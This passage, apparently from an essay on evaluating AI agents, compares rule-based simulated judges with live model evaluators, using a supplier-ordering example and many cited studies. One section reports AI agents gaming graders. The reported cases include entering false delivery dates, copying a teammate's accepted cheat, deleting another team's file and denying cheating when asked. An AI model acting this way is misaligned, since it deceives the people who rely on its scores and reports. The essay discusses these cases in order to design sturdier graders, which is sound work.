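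GPT-4o is now an old model. Im's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are better, but they show how much a judge's strictness can depend on its prompt. Sol missed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes when it judged without the policy document. When given the document, it caught all 11 but also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct runs as failures.

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge is more reliable when it answers one narrow question at a time. They used 2,458 yes-or-no checks, each pairing a single requirement with either a research report or the full record of a coding agent's work. Two groups of people independently labelled every check and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers resolved the rest by going back to the evidence.

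| Task | Average length | Best judge | Its balanced accuracy | Human annotators' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 7,100 tokens | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| Coding records | 49,400 tokens | GPT-5.4 | 89.4 | 90.5 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of met requirements that the judge recognises as met and the share of unmet requirements that it recognises as unmet. Guessing would score 50%. The best judges matched the final labels about as accurately as the human annotators did. This comparison slightly overstates the annotators' accuracy, because the final labels came partly from their answers. It may also overstate the judges' accuracy, because the researchers had removed the roughly 6% of requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

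Judges often accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement, or added conditions that the requirement didn't contain. In one example of the first error, a judge had to decide whether an assistant had avoided revealing its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to share a secret key but cited the hidden instruction behind the refusal. The judge answered yes because the key was safe, even though the assistant had revealed the instruction.

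The best judges also made different mistakes. Among three leading models, the average overlap between their sets of errors was 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding records. A second judge could therefore flag many of the first one's errors for a person to review. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict with coding records and too lenient with research reports, so a researcher can't correct its grades with one fixed adjustment.

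Peng and colleagues also found that every model they tested lost accuracy on coding records, often by more than ten points, when given four or five requirements per call. Taking a majority vote over three to five calls helped, but it couldn't remove errors that the judge made every time.

A fixed rule also repeats its mistake on every case with the same wording until someone notices, but the mistake is easier to repair. If the parser rejects "9 d.", one line of code fixes every affected case, and the researcher can regrade all the saved runs to see which verdicts change. If the parser is inside the agent, the researcher has to repeat the affected runs, because a different rating could have led to a different order.

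### Agents that know the rule

The errors described so far are accidental. An agent can also satisfy a rule without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Fixed rules are especially vulnerable to this because a trick that works once will work every time.

Suppose a grader checks whether an order meets the deadline by reading the delivery date that the agent entered in the order. The agent could order from C, enter 9 days instead of 12, and pass. Reading the date from C's original quote instead would prevent this.

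An agent can also exploit an inside judge if it chooses which records to send it. In the earlier case where C cuts its defect rate, the expired 14-day policy produces a higher top rating than the current one. An agent trained to get the highest possible rating could learn to submit the expired policy, which is another reason to score its choices from the true records.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how often agents take such shortcuts, using 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

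If an agent retrieves records of earlier decisions, and those records include an order that passed grading with a false delivery date, the agent may copy the method. Vaid studied agents that shared their work on a task, so the rates may not apply to a purchasing agent. Keeping graded runs out of the records is still an easy precaution.

Recent models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate was 62.8%, for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

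Faisal also describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A rule that checked only free space would have passed the agent.

A low cheating rate in one test doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, so asking the agent isn't a reliable check.

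Differences in how often agents cheat can also distort a comparison. Suppose two agents each complete 60 of 100 tasks honestly. The first never cheats, and the second tricks the grader on 15 of the tasks it couldn't do. They score 60 and 75, so the second looks better at the job.

An agent with a search tool may be able to find the answers to a test without having to trick the grader. NIST calls this solution contamination: the agent solves a task with information that the test's designers didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in real use. In the supplier test, this could happen if someone saved the answer key in the same store as the purchasing policies. A search for "best supplier" might then return the reference choice. The hit rate wouldn't reveal the problem, but the evidence path would show which file the agent had opened. NIST used software to search records of agents'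 runs for cheating and had people confirm each case the software reported. It warns that the software may have missed other cases.

Developers can exploit a known rule too, sometimes without meaning to. If B is the right answer for most test orders under a "no deadline" fallback, a developer tuning the agent for a higher score may find that it scores just as well with fewer searches. The agent would then do badly on real orders where the deadline matters.

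Keeping the rule secret would make this harder, but it would also prevent other researchers from checking the rule or repeating the test. Publishing the code and keeping some of the orders private is a reasonable compromise. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. The designer can also test the grader with programs that try to cheat, such as one that always picks the cheapest supplier, one that always asks a person for help, and one that enters false delivery dates. If the program that enters false dates passes, the grader needs fixing before anyone uses it to compare agents. Meng and colleagues took a similar precaution by requiring each grading script to mark down a deliberately broken solution.

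## Why results can change when a live model does the judging

Suppose the company tests its agent with the simulated judge, likes the results, and then uses a live evaluator for real orders. For one order, the retriever returns the current policy and a note from the safety team that Supplier B is suspended until its audit is complete. The simulated judge's rule has no field for suspensions, so it still rates the suppliers 55, 60 and 0 and picks B. An evaluator that takes the note into account would pick A.

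A live model can also do worse than the rule. Say the right records arrive for 100 orders, and five of those orders include a note that changes the best choice. The rule gets 95 right. A live evaluator that catches all five notes but misjudges three ordinary orders gets 97, and one that misjudges 12 ordinary orders gets 88. The rule's accuracy is therefore neither a ceiling nor a floor for live performance. (If the rule also defined the reference choice, the test would count A as a mistake on the suspended-supplier order.)

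| Situation | Simulated judge | Live evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| An expired policy arrives with the current one | Applies its rule for conflicts every time | May use either deadline |
| The suppliers appear in a different order | Gives the same ratings | May favour a position in the list |
| A quote includes sales talk | Ignores it | May give it weight |
| The policy is missing | Uses its fallback value | May rely on remembered facts, or refuse |
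| The policy says "before the next scheduled maintenance" | Can't read a deadline | May work out the date from other records |
| A note suspends B | Picks B | Picks A if it notices the note and acts on it |

### Unclear wording and exceptions

Language models can be very good at extracting values from prose. In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026), three small models each read 30 written test reports and filled in the required fields without a mistake. A live model might therefore correctly interpret a maintenance clause that a simple parser fails to parse.

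Knowing when to depart from a policy is harder. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) tested 13 models and 303 people on six scenarios in which following a stated policy might be unreasonable. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has asked the shopper to pay no more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Most people (92.3%) bought it, while the models mostly refused. In another, a shop accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Most people (72.7%) would process the return, but the models usually would not.

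The researchers varied how far each case departed from the policy, which gave 60 combinations of scenario and severity. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60, and less often than Google's Gemini models in 48. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be more flexible.

If a supplier's parts would arrive an hour after the deadline, a human buyer might phone the factory and accept the offer, but a live evaluator might exclude it, as the rule does. The suspension note is an easier exception for a strict model to make, because acting on it means obeying a prohibition rather than relaxing one.

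### Position, surroundings and sales talk

A live model's score can depend on where a fact appears and what surrounds it. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a document and a copy with one altered sentence, and asked them to rate how similar the two were from 0 to 100. The alteration inserted "not", swapped "and" with "or", or replaced a name.

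For five of the models, scores differed by at most about a point depending on whether the altered sentence was in the first or second half of the document. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 deducted up to 5.3 and 6.0 more points, respectively, when it came early. Placing the sentence in an unrelated document raised scores in 19 of 21 combinations of model and alteration, by up to 9.7 points.

The scoring instructions had a larger effect on Gemma, the only model tested with several versions of them. Under the original prompt, Gemma gave documents with an added "not" a mean score of 81. The mean was 91 when the researchers removed the descriptions of the score bands, and 64 when they used a rubric adapted from an established benchmark.

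These figures measure the similarity of documents, so they don't measure how much a supplier's rating would change. B leads A by 5 points, so a 6-point drop in B's rating alone would reverse the choice, but the same drop in both ratings would not.

Position affects choices between products too. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had models shop in a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows of four, in random positions. In their statistical model, moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen over any product that stayed put by about 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, while Claude favoured the middle two.

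Position effects remained when the models received a plain data list instead of a web page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted its position bias from the bottom row to the top, so a company's agent could start placing different orders even if the company had changed nothing.

Sellers can influence a live evaluator through the text of an offer. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this influence in money. They showed models two matched products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. They used the price increase as the sentence's monetary value.

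Six kinds of added text each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, so they looked equally strong, but their value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. Most of the models were older, and GPT-4o was the main reference.

Suppose A's quote includes such a sentence, and a live evaluator otherwise weighs price and defects exactly as the rule does. If the sentence is worth 21.4%, A's price of 400 counts as 400/1.214, or about 329. A's score then rises from 55 to about 62, which beats B's 60. If the sentence is worth 1.6%, A scores only 55.6 and B keeps the order. A's score under the rule stays at 55 in either case, because the rule uses only the price, delivery and defect fields.

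Averaging can also hide order effects. If a model always picks the first of two products and the researcher alternates their positions, the model will choose each product half the time, which Buecheler and colleagues point out looks like indifference.

Agents may react much more strongly than people do to features such as order, ratings, price and nudges. In over 80,000 trials with 17 models, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that these features shifted agents' choices, in some cases by 90 percentage points or more. The corresponding shifts for people were 4 to 10 points.

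### Distractors and remembered facts

A distractor is a retrieved passage that is about the right subject but doesn't contain the answer. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) measures how misleading a passage is by giving it to a model with no other passages. The model should decline to answer, so the passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway. The paper calls passages above 0.8 hard distractors and those below 0.2 weak ones.

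Seven models then received the correct passage together with one distractor. A weak distractor lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and a hard one by about 6 to 11. In one example, a model had to name the film that featured the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* only to say that its connection to the song was a popular misconception, but the model gave that film as its answer. A record saying that a 14-day deadline no longer applies could mislead a live evaluator in the same way.

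Better retrieval can make the irrelevant passages it returns more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues found that adding a re-ranker, a second model that reorders the search results, increased the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages among the top five. An irrelevant passage that both the retriever and the re-ranker rank highly also tends to distract the model that reads it.

In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) surrounded one relevant passage with either four weak or four hard distractors. Both sets get the same score on standard retrieval measures, but six models were 5 to 9 points less accurate with the hard distractors.

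Those experiments used models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, which are small or old by current standards. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) notes that distractors often do less harm to recent models. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 270 questions about long documents. Adding four distractors on the same topic lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 76.3% to 70.7%. Adding four documents from other questions lowered it only to 74.8%, so most of the harm came from the shared topic rather than the added length. Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy barely changed.

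These distractors all lacked the answer, whereas an expired policy contains a plausible wrong one. Conflicting records seem to reduce accuracy more. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), a model's accuracy on medical questions fell from 35.1% to 22.8% when one retrieved document was changed to conflict with the answer. Murshed's models also did far worse when the store kept old versions of facts beside the current ones.

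Live models can also draw on facts from training, depending on their instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model answered 83.7% of questions about well-known subjects correctly without any passages, about six percentage points more than with retrieved passages. It named the San Francisco 49ers as Kaepernick's team when it had no passages, but replied "Not enough information" when given the retrieved ones. It declined to answer in all 147 runs in which it received three true but off-topic passages.

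The model had been told to answer only from the passages, and it did so even when it could have answered correctly without them. The comparison isn't exact, because the run without passages needed different instructions. One line in a live evaluator's prompt could similarly determine whether, when the policy is missing, the evaluator guesses a typical deadline or refuses to rate the suppliers. Either response would change *b*, the agent's accuracy when the right parameters don't arrive.

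### How two retrievers can swap places

Distractors can reverse a comparison between retrievers. Suppose retriever X finds the right policy for 90% of orders but returns many distractors with it, while retriever Y finds it for 82% and returns none. For both, *b* is 0.25.

The simulated judge selects the policy by date and always applies it correctly, so *a*, its accuracy when it has the right parameters, is 1 for both retrievers. A live evaluator applies the right policy correctly 80% of the time with retriever X and 97% of the time with retriever Y.

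| | Retriever X | Retriever Y |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated judge | 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.925 | 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.865 |
| Live evaluator | 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.745 | 0.82 × 0.97 + 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.840 |

X leads by 6 points with the rule-based simulated judge but trails by 9.5 with the live model. A company that used the simulated judge to choose its retriever would pick the wrong one.

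The 17-point gap between 80% and 97% is larger than most of the measured effects of distractors that lack an answer, although Murshed's conflicting records produced a bigger one. But the reversal doesn't need a gap that large. Rearranging the formula gives accuracy as *b* + *h* × (*a* − *b*), so Y wins whenever

(*a* for Y − *b*) / (*a* for X − *b*) > *h* for X / *h* for Y

With these hit rates, the right side is 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10. If *a* is 0.97 for Y, Y wins when *a* for X drops below about 0.906, a gap of 6.4 points. For a more realistic check, the table takes *a* from the *MUDDLE* results. It uses each model's accuracy with the source document alone for Y, and its accuracy with four on-topic distractors for X. The hit rates and *b* are still invented.

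| Model | *a* for Y | *a* for X | Accuracy with X | Accuracy with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 70.7% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 68.2% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 72.6% | 67.8% | 64.6% |

Y wins with two of the three models. Its leads are small, and Luo and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. But they do show that the better retriever can depend on which model reads the results, even with the same retrievers and orders. This effect can't appear with a simulated judge, because its *a* is the same for both retrievers.

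### Model judges and model-based rankers

A live evaluator may also give higher scores to a retriever that works in a similar way. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, compared several ways of reordering the top 100 results of a keyword search. One ideal ranking sorted the passages by their human grades, and seven others used language models to judge relevance. The table gives some of the NDCG scores for the 2019 TREC queries.

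| Ranking method | Score from human grades | Score from Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by human grades | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.506 | 0.712 |

With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, all seven model-based rankings scored higher than the ideal one. The ideal ranking was built from the human assessors' grades, so it was bound to win under those grades. Gemini and the rankers probably shared preferences that the assessors didn't. Random disagreement between Gemini and the assessors would have narrowed the ideal ranking's lead, but it probably wouldn't have put every model-based ranking ahead. Balog and colleagues treat the shared preferences as bias, though some of them could reflect errors in the human grades.

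The judge also misjudged some small differences between rankings. The researchers made five damaged versions of the ideal ranking by swapping some of the best results with some of the worst. The differences between all 15 pairs of rankings were statistically significant under the human grades, but Gemini 1.5 Pro put three of the pairs in the wrong order.

This judge is now old, and it graded search results rather than suppliers. A similar problem could still arise if a company used one model family both to re-rank its policies and to rate its suppliers. A passage that the re-ranker wrongly ranked as important might then also skew the evaluator's ratings. The simulated judge doesn't have this problem, because a convincing passage without a deadline has no effect on its ratings.

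### When a simplification changes the choice

Every simulated judge leaves something out, but an omission matters only if it changes which option wins. If the rule puts supplier B 5 points ahead of supplier A, an omitted fact changes the winner only if it would raise A's score relative to B's by more than 5 points. A customs charge that lowers both scores by 8 points leaves B ahead, while one that lowers only B's score by 8 points gives A the order.

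Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, built a test around this distinction, using a simulator that predicts how fast a computer system will answer requests to a language model. Engineers use such simulators to choose between designs without building each one. The researchers changed one calculation in the simulator, for example by limiting the credit for reusing earlier work. They then looked for pairs of workloads for which the altered simulator recommended the same design. The original simulator recommended that design for one workload and a different design for the other.

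They found 29 such pairs. In each, the same simplification changed the predicted speeds for both workloads but changed the choice of design for only one. The researchers chose the workloads to produce this contrast, so the pairs don't show how often simplifications mislead engineers in practice. The "right" design is the one that came out best in the original simulator, which may be wrong about real hardware.

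The suspension note works the same way. Suppose the rule picks supplier B on two orders, each with a note about a suspended supplier. If the first note is about C, the choice stands because C was already excluded, but if the second is about B, the choice on that order is wrong. We can't identify the wrong choice from the simulated judge's overall accuracy.

Hwang and colleagues also asked 13 language models to choose the best design after reading the altered simulator's code and results. The problems came in pairs, and always following the recommendation would solve only one in each pair. GPT-6 Astra solved both problems in 79 of 87 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 65, but the other 11 models did so less than half the time. About a quarter of the responses that correctly identified the flaw still chose the wrong design, some by rejecting a recommendation that was still right. Listing a rule's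 omissions is therefore useful but not enough. Having both the rule and a live model judge a sample of orders is a better guide to which omissions matter.

### Does a model with explicit criteria become a rule?

According to one argument, the difference between the two kinds of judge should disappear if the live model's instructions are precise enough. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) make this argument in *Too Human to Model*, using a thought experiment about simulating how new products spread. In the standard model, each simulated person adopts a product with a probability that depends on advertising and on how many neighbours have adopted it. The thought experiment replaces these people with language-model agents, such as an enthusiast named Novy and a traditionalist named Stony, who discuss the product once a year.

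The agents then have to decide whether to adopt the product. If the designer tells them to count the friends who have adopted it and compare its price with a threshold, the count and the price determine the decision, so the conversations serve no purpose. Zeng and colleagues conclude that this reduces the simulation to a rule-based model.

The same reasoning applies to a live evaluator whose prompt contains the supplier formula and all the values used in it. A dozen lines of code could do the same calculation. If the model applied the formula perfectly, the simulated judge would predict its choices exactly.

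Some experiments come close to this. In the mock store, the newest models made almost no mistakes when told to stay within a budget or to choose a particular brand or colour. In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, a frontier model received a shared rule and records of past decisions, then decided 360 borderline cases. It got 347 right, compared with 348 for a neural network edited to apply the rule with its exceptions. This result comes from six calls on one set of data. When the model wrote out its rules, two calls with the same input gave the same answers on the test cases, but their written rules disagreed on 450 other possible cases, so agreement on a test set doesn't guarantee agreement on later orders.

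Other models follow explicit criteria poorly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) told open-weight models how likely an answer was to be correct and how high that probability had to be before they should give it. When the required probability rose by 40 percentage points, the level at which OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 models started answering rose by only 7 to 31 points, and in Tulu 3 it fell. On average, the models adjusted more to the threshold when the prompt contained only the numbers, without a question or a proposed answer. This fits Zeng and colleagues' argument in one respect, since the models behaved more like a rule when they had less other text to read.

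Allouah and colleagues found something similar with shopping instructions. Telling a model to be price-sensitive made it respond more to price, but its choices still depended on position. Telling it to ignore position made little difference.

A model's choices can also follow a consistent rule that differs from the one it describes. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fitted a weighted formula to models' past choices and found that it predicted new ones well, but the attribute a model named as most important matched the most important one in the formula only 61% of the time. If a researcher asked the live evaluator how it rates suppliers and turned the answer into code, the simulated judge might give the wrong weight to defects.

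Combining a live model with a fixed formula doesn't necessarily remove the variation either. In one test by Aksoy and colleagues, Gemma broke each of two documents into short statements of fact, and a program calculated how many statements they shared. Identical documents should have scored 100 but averaged 58, because Gemma often phrased the same fact differently. It described a ship as "the half-built sloop" in one list and as "Stork" in the other, and the program counted these as different. Asking for a few named fields, such as a deadline in days, makes this error much less likely, which may be why the small models read all 30 test reports correctly.

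Zeng and colleagues' argument therefore holds for the job a designer gives the model, but it doesn't reliably predict how the model will do that job. If the formula covers everything that matters, the live model can only match the code or make mistakes. But if the records might contain something like B's suspension, the prompt has to allow the model to act on it. A prompt to rate suppliers only by price, delivery and defects could lead even a careful model to choose B.

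## Checking a simulated judge against people and live models

Before relying on the supplier rule, a company needs to know how often the rule's verdicts differ from those of experienced buyers and of the live model that will rate the suppliers. A few hundred orders are often enough to measure this, as long as nobody picked them for being easy to judge.

### A procedure

1. Write down the claim that the simulated judge is meant to support.
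2. Draw a random sample of cases.
3. Have people and at least one live evaluator judge the sample.
4. Compare their verdicts with the rule's on individual cases, on the ranking of systems and on each type of case.

Which comparison matters most depends on the claim. If the claim is that one retriever leads to better orders than another, the rule only has to rank the two as buyers would. If the claim is that an agent chooses well 84% of the time, the rule's errors have to cancel out, or someone has to correct for them. If the rule is meant to predict a live model's choices, it has to match them case by case.

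Recording the claim in advance also stops a researcher from picking whichever comparison turned out best. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, froze their prompt, sample, hypotheses and analysis code before collecting their main results. They later changed the plan twice, once by dropping a sixth judge after seeing some results. They disclosed both changes, so readers can allow for them.

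*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends that people label a random draw from the full set, with at least 30 cases per system and the same cases for every system. Anyone adjusting the judge, even just by rewording its prompt, should use other cases to do so. A random draw may contain few unusual orders, such as those with a suspended supplier. The researcher can add a second batch of these but should report it separately so that it doesn't distort the overall rate.

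Like experts who supply reference choices, the buyers shouldn't see the rule's ratings. They should see any notes that came with the order, but not one another's answers. At least two buyers should judge each order, because a rule can hardly be expected to agree with them more than they agree with each other. The live evaluator should work from the same retrieved records as the rule. Otherwise, a difference between their ratings might come from differences in their evidence.

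### Agreement on cases and agreement on rankings

Suppose a language model reads the suppliers' ratings and records, then places the orders. The rule uses the correct records and passes an order if it went to the top-rated supplier. Buyers check a random sample of 200 orders and pass those they consider right.

| | Buyers pass | Buyers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rule passes | 156 | 2 |
| Rule fails | 10 | 32 |

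The rule agrees with the buyers on 188 orders, or 94%, and Cohen's kappa is 0.81. But suppose 20 of the orders came with a note about a supplier, including all 10 that only the buyers passed. In those 10, the agent had avoided a suspended supplier and the rule marked it wrong. Agreement is then 99% on orders without a note and 50% on orders with one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of the same pattern in model judges, which can agree with experts on routine work but miss most subtle defects.

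Comparing numerical ratings takes more than one statistic. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, reports both the correlation between judge and human scores and the average size of the gap between them, because a judge that is always too strict by the same amount can still correlate highly with people. Taking 10 points off every acceptable supplier's score wouldn't change which one wins, but it would matter if the company rejected all offers below 55 points, because B would drop from 60 to 50.

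High agreement can also accompany a wrong ranking. Here are two invented agents with 1,000 orders each.

| | Buyers pass | Rule wrongly fails | Rule wrongly passes | Rule passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 840 | 50 | 0 | 790 |
| Agent 2 | 820 | 0 | 30 | 850 |

The rule agrees with the buyers on 95% of Agent 1's orders and 97% of Agent 2's. Yet the buyers put Agent 1 ahead by 2 points, and the rule puts Agent 2 ahead by 6. The rule can shift the gap between two agents by as much as the sum of its two disagreement rates, which is 8 points here. The shift is largest when the rule's errors lower one agent's score and raise the other's. That could happen if Agent 1 acts on notes about suspended suppliers and Agent 2 ignores them.

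Agichtein and colleagues' programs, by contrast, ranked most search systems correctly despite imperfect labels. Han and Kim tested whether live judges do the same. They had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which a user had already voted, then ranked nine chatbots by each model's verdicts. The last column is derived from the study's rank correlations.

| Judge | Kappa with users' votes | Chatbot pairs ranked differently from users, out of 36 |
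|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 15 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku often disagreed with users but ranked the chatbots almost as the users did. The kappas are low partly because each judgment was compared with a single user's vote, and partly because the study excluded users' ties but counted judges' ties as disagreements. Nine chatbots are also too few to distinguish the judges precisely.

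Checking one model judge against another can't replace human labels. The users' votes showed a clear winner in 23 of the chatbot comparisons. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked that winner in 22, and both got the same one wrong. Haiku and Luna reached the same conclusion in only eight comparisons, and one of those conclusions was wrong. Without the users' votes, a researcher couldn't have told which shared conclusions were wrong.

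### When the live model is a poor yardstick

If the rule and a live evaluator disagree, the live evaluator may be wrong. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) examined a common way of choosing which agent to release, in which one language model plays the customers, another scores the conversations, and the company releases the agent with the higher score. The paper compared these scores with tau2-bench's own scoring for 25 combinations of model and temperature setting.

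The two rankings were close overall, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the main judge ranked the less successful one higher 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for wider gaps. A company choosing between two versions of its agent will often face a close comparison. The 95% interval for the 31% is about 12% to 50%, and guessing would give 50%.

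Some of those may be errors in the benchmark, since Im found that its scoring also misjudges some runs. Averaging four judges didn't lower the 31% error rate. Excluding pairs whose gap was within the judge's sampling noise lowered it to 14.8% of the remaining pairs.

Human ratings can mislead too if the researcher asks the wrong question. Three people rated their satisfaction with 150 of the conversations without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. They found 40 conversations satisfying, but the agent had failed in 23 of them (57.5%). The failure rate for the whole sample was 57.3%, so satisfying conversations were no more likely than others to have succeeded.

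The main model judge, which received the agent's tool calls and the customer's goal, did better. Across the full set, 40.2% of conversations had failed, compared with 20.0% of those the main judge accepted. Among conversations accepted by a model that received neither the tool calls nor the goal, 32.7% had failed. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence each model received. That is plausible, but the instructions also differed, because only the main judge was told to consider whether the agent had resolved the task.

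In the supplier test, buyers should therefore see the policy and the final order when they judge whether the order was right. A buyer who reads only the agent's polite summary might approve an order from C. The live evaluator should also come from a different model family than the agent. In *GAUGE*, a Claude judge favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points more than a GPT judge did, on a 7-point scale.

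Bodhwani and colleagues recommend repeating the check when the judge, the simulated customers or the set of agents changes. They tried to correct the judge's scores statistically, but the improvement disappeared on data they hadn't used for the correction.

### Correcting the rule with a few human labels

The buyers' labels can also correct the rule's score on a much larger set of orders. The method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For a pass rate, the formula is

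corrected rate = rule's rate on the large set − (rule's rate − people's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose the rule passes 80% of 2,000 further orders. In the separate sample of 200, the buyers passed 10 orders that the rule failed and failed 2 that it passed. The rule's pass rate in that sample was therefore 8/200, or 4 percentage points, lower than the buyers'. Adding this difference to 80% gives a corrected rate of 84%.

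The standard error has two parts, because both the correction and the rule's rate come from samples:

standard error = √(variance of (rule − people)/*n* + variance of rule/*N*)

Here *n* is the number of labelled orders, 200, and *N* is the number of other orders, 2,000. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the rule's and the buyers' verdicts differ by 1 on 12 of the 200 labelled orders, so the variance of the difference is 12/200 − 0.04² = 0.0584. The variance of the rule's verdicts is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error is √(0.0584/200 + 0.16/2,000), or about 0.019.

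| Method | Pass rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone, 2,000 orders | 80% | 0.009 | 78.2–81.8% |
| Buyers alone, 200 orders | 83% | 0.027 | 77.8–88.2% |
| Rule corrected by buyers | 84% | 0.019 | 80.2–87.8% |

Without the rule, the buyers would have to label about 380 orders to match the corrected estimate's precision. The rule alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval ignores the rule's bias and doesn't include 84%. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found the same problem when comparing translation systems. Intervals based only on a language model's scores were very narrow and contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of 95%. After correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

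Newer versions of the method multiply the rule's scores by a weight, so that a poor rule counts for less. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the result is worth:

effective labels = *n* / (1 − ρ² × (1 − *n*/total))

The total includes the labelled cases, and ρ is the correlation between the rule's scores and people's. In the supplier sample, ρ² is about 0.66 and the total is 2,200, so 200 labels combined with the rule's scores give an estimate as precise as about 500 labels would alone. The best weight is about 0.68, which lowers the standard error to about 0.017.

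If ρ is 0, the formula returns the original 200, so the method gains nothing. Without the weight, a poor rule can make the simple correction less precise than the buyers' labels alone. This would have happened here if the rule and the buyers had disagreed on 26 or more of the 200 orders, with the same net difference of eight. In Arawjo's simulations, the method was worthwhile from a ρ² of about 0.4, where it made the labels as useful as roughly 1.5 times as many, and it gained almost nothing below 0.2.

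In a comparison of two retrievers, the relevant correlation is between the rule's score differences and the buyers' score differences. The researcher calculates each difference by subtracting one retriever's score from the other's on the same order. A rule's scores might closely track which orders are difficult for both retrievers but only weakly track which retriever did better. They would then correlate well with the buyers' scores on each retriever's orders and still save almost no labels in the comparison.

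Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, corrections of this kind can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The supplier rule can beat that limit because it is right about 94% of the orders, while the agent gets only about 84% right. If the agent improved to 97%, the limit would apply, and the same rule could become less useful.

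The correction also assumes that nobody has used the labelled orders to tune the rule, and that those orders come from the same mix as the rest. If notes about suppliers became twice as common, the rule would undercount by about 9 points, and adding 4 would no longer be enough.

A small sample can hide a rule's errors. A rule that is wrong about 5% of orders has a 21% chance of matching the buyers on all 30 orders in a sample, and the formula would then treat it as perfect. Gao and colleagues also found that the standard significance test can produce too many false positives when there are few labels. They suggest a permutation test instead, which compares the observed difference with those produced by randomly swapping the two systems' scores.

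Model scores need the correction even when they agree closely with human scores. Arawjo demonstrates this with 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Six language models scored the essays, and their average agreed with trained raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which researchers usually call "substantial". The uncorrected model scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The models had scored one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 too low on a 1-to-5 scale.

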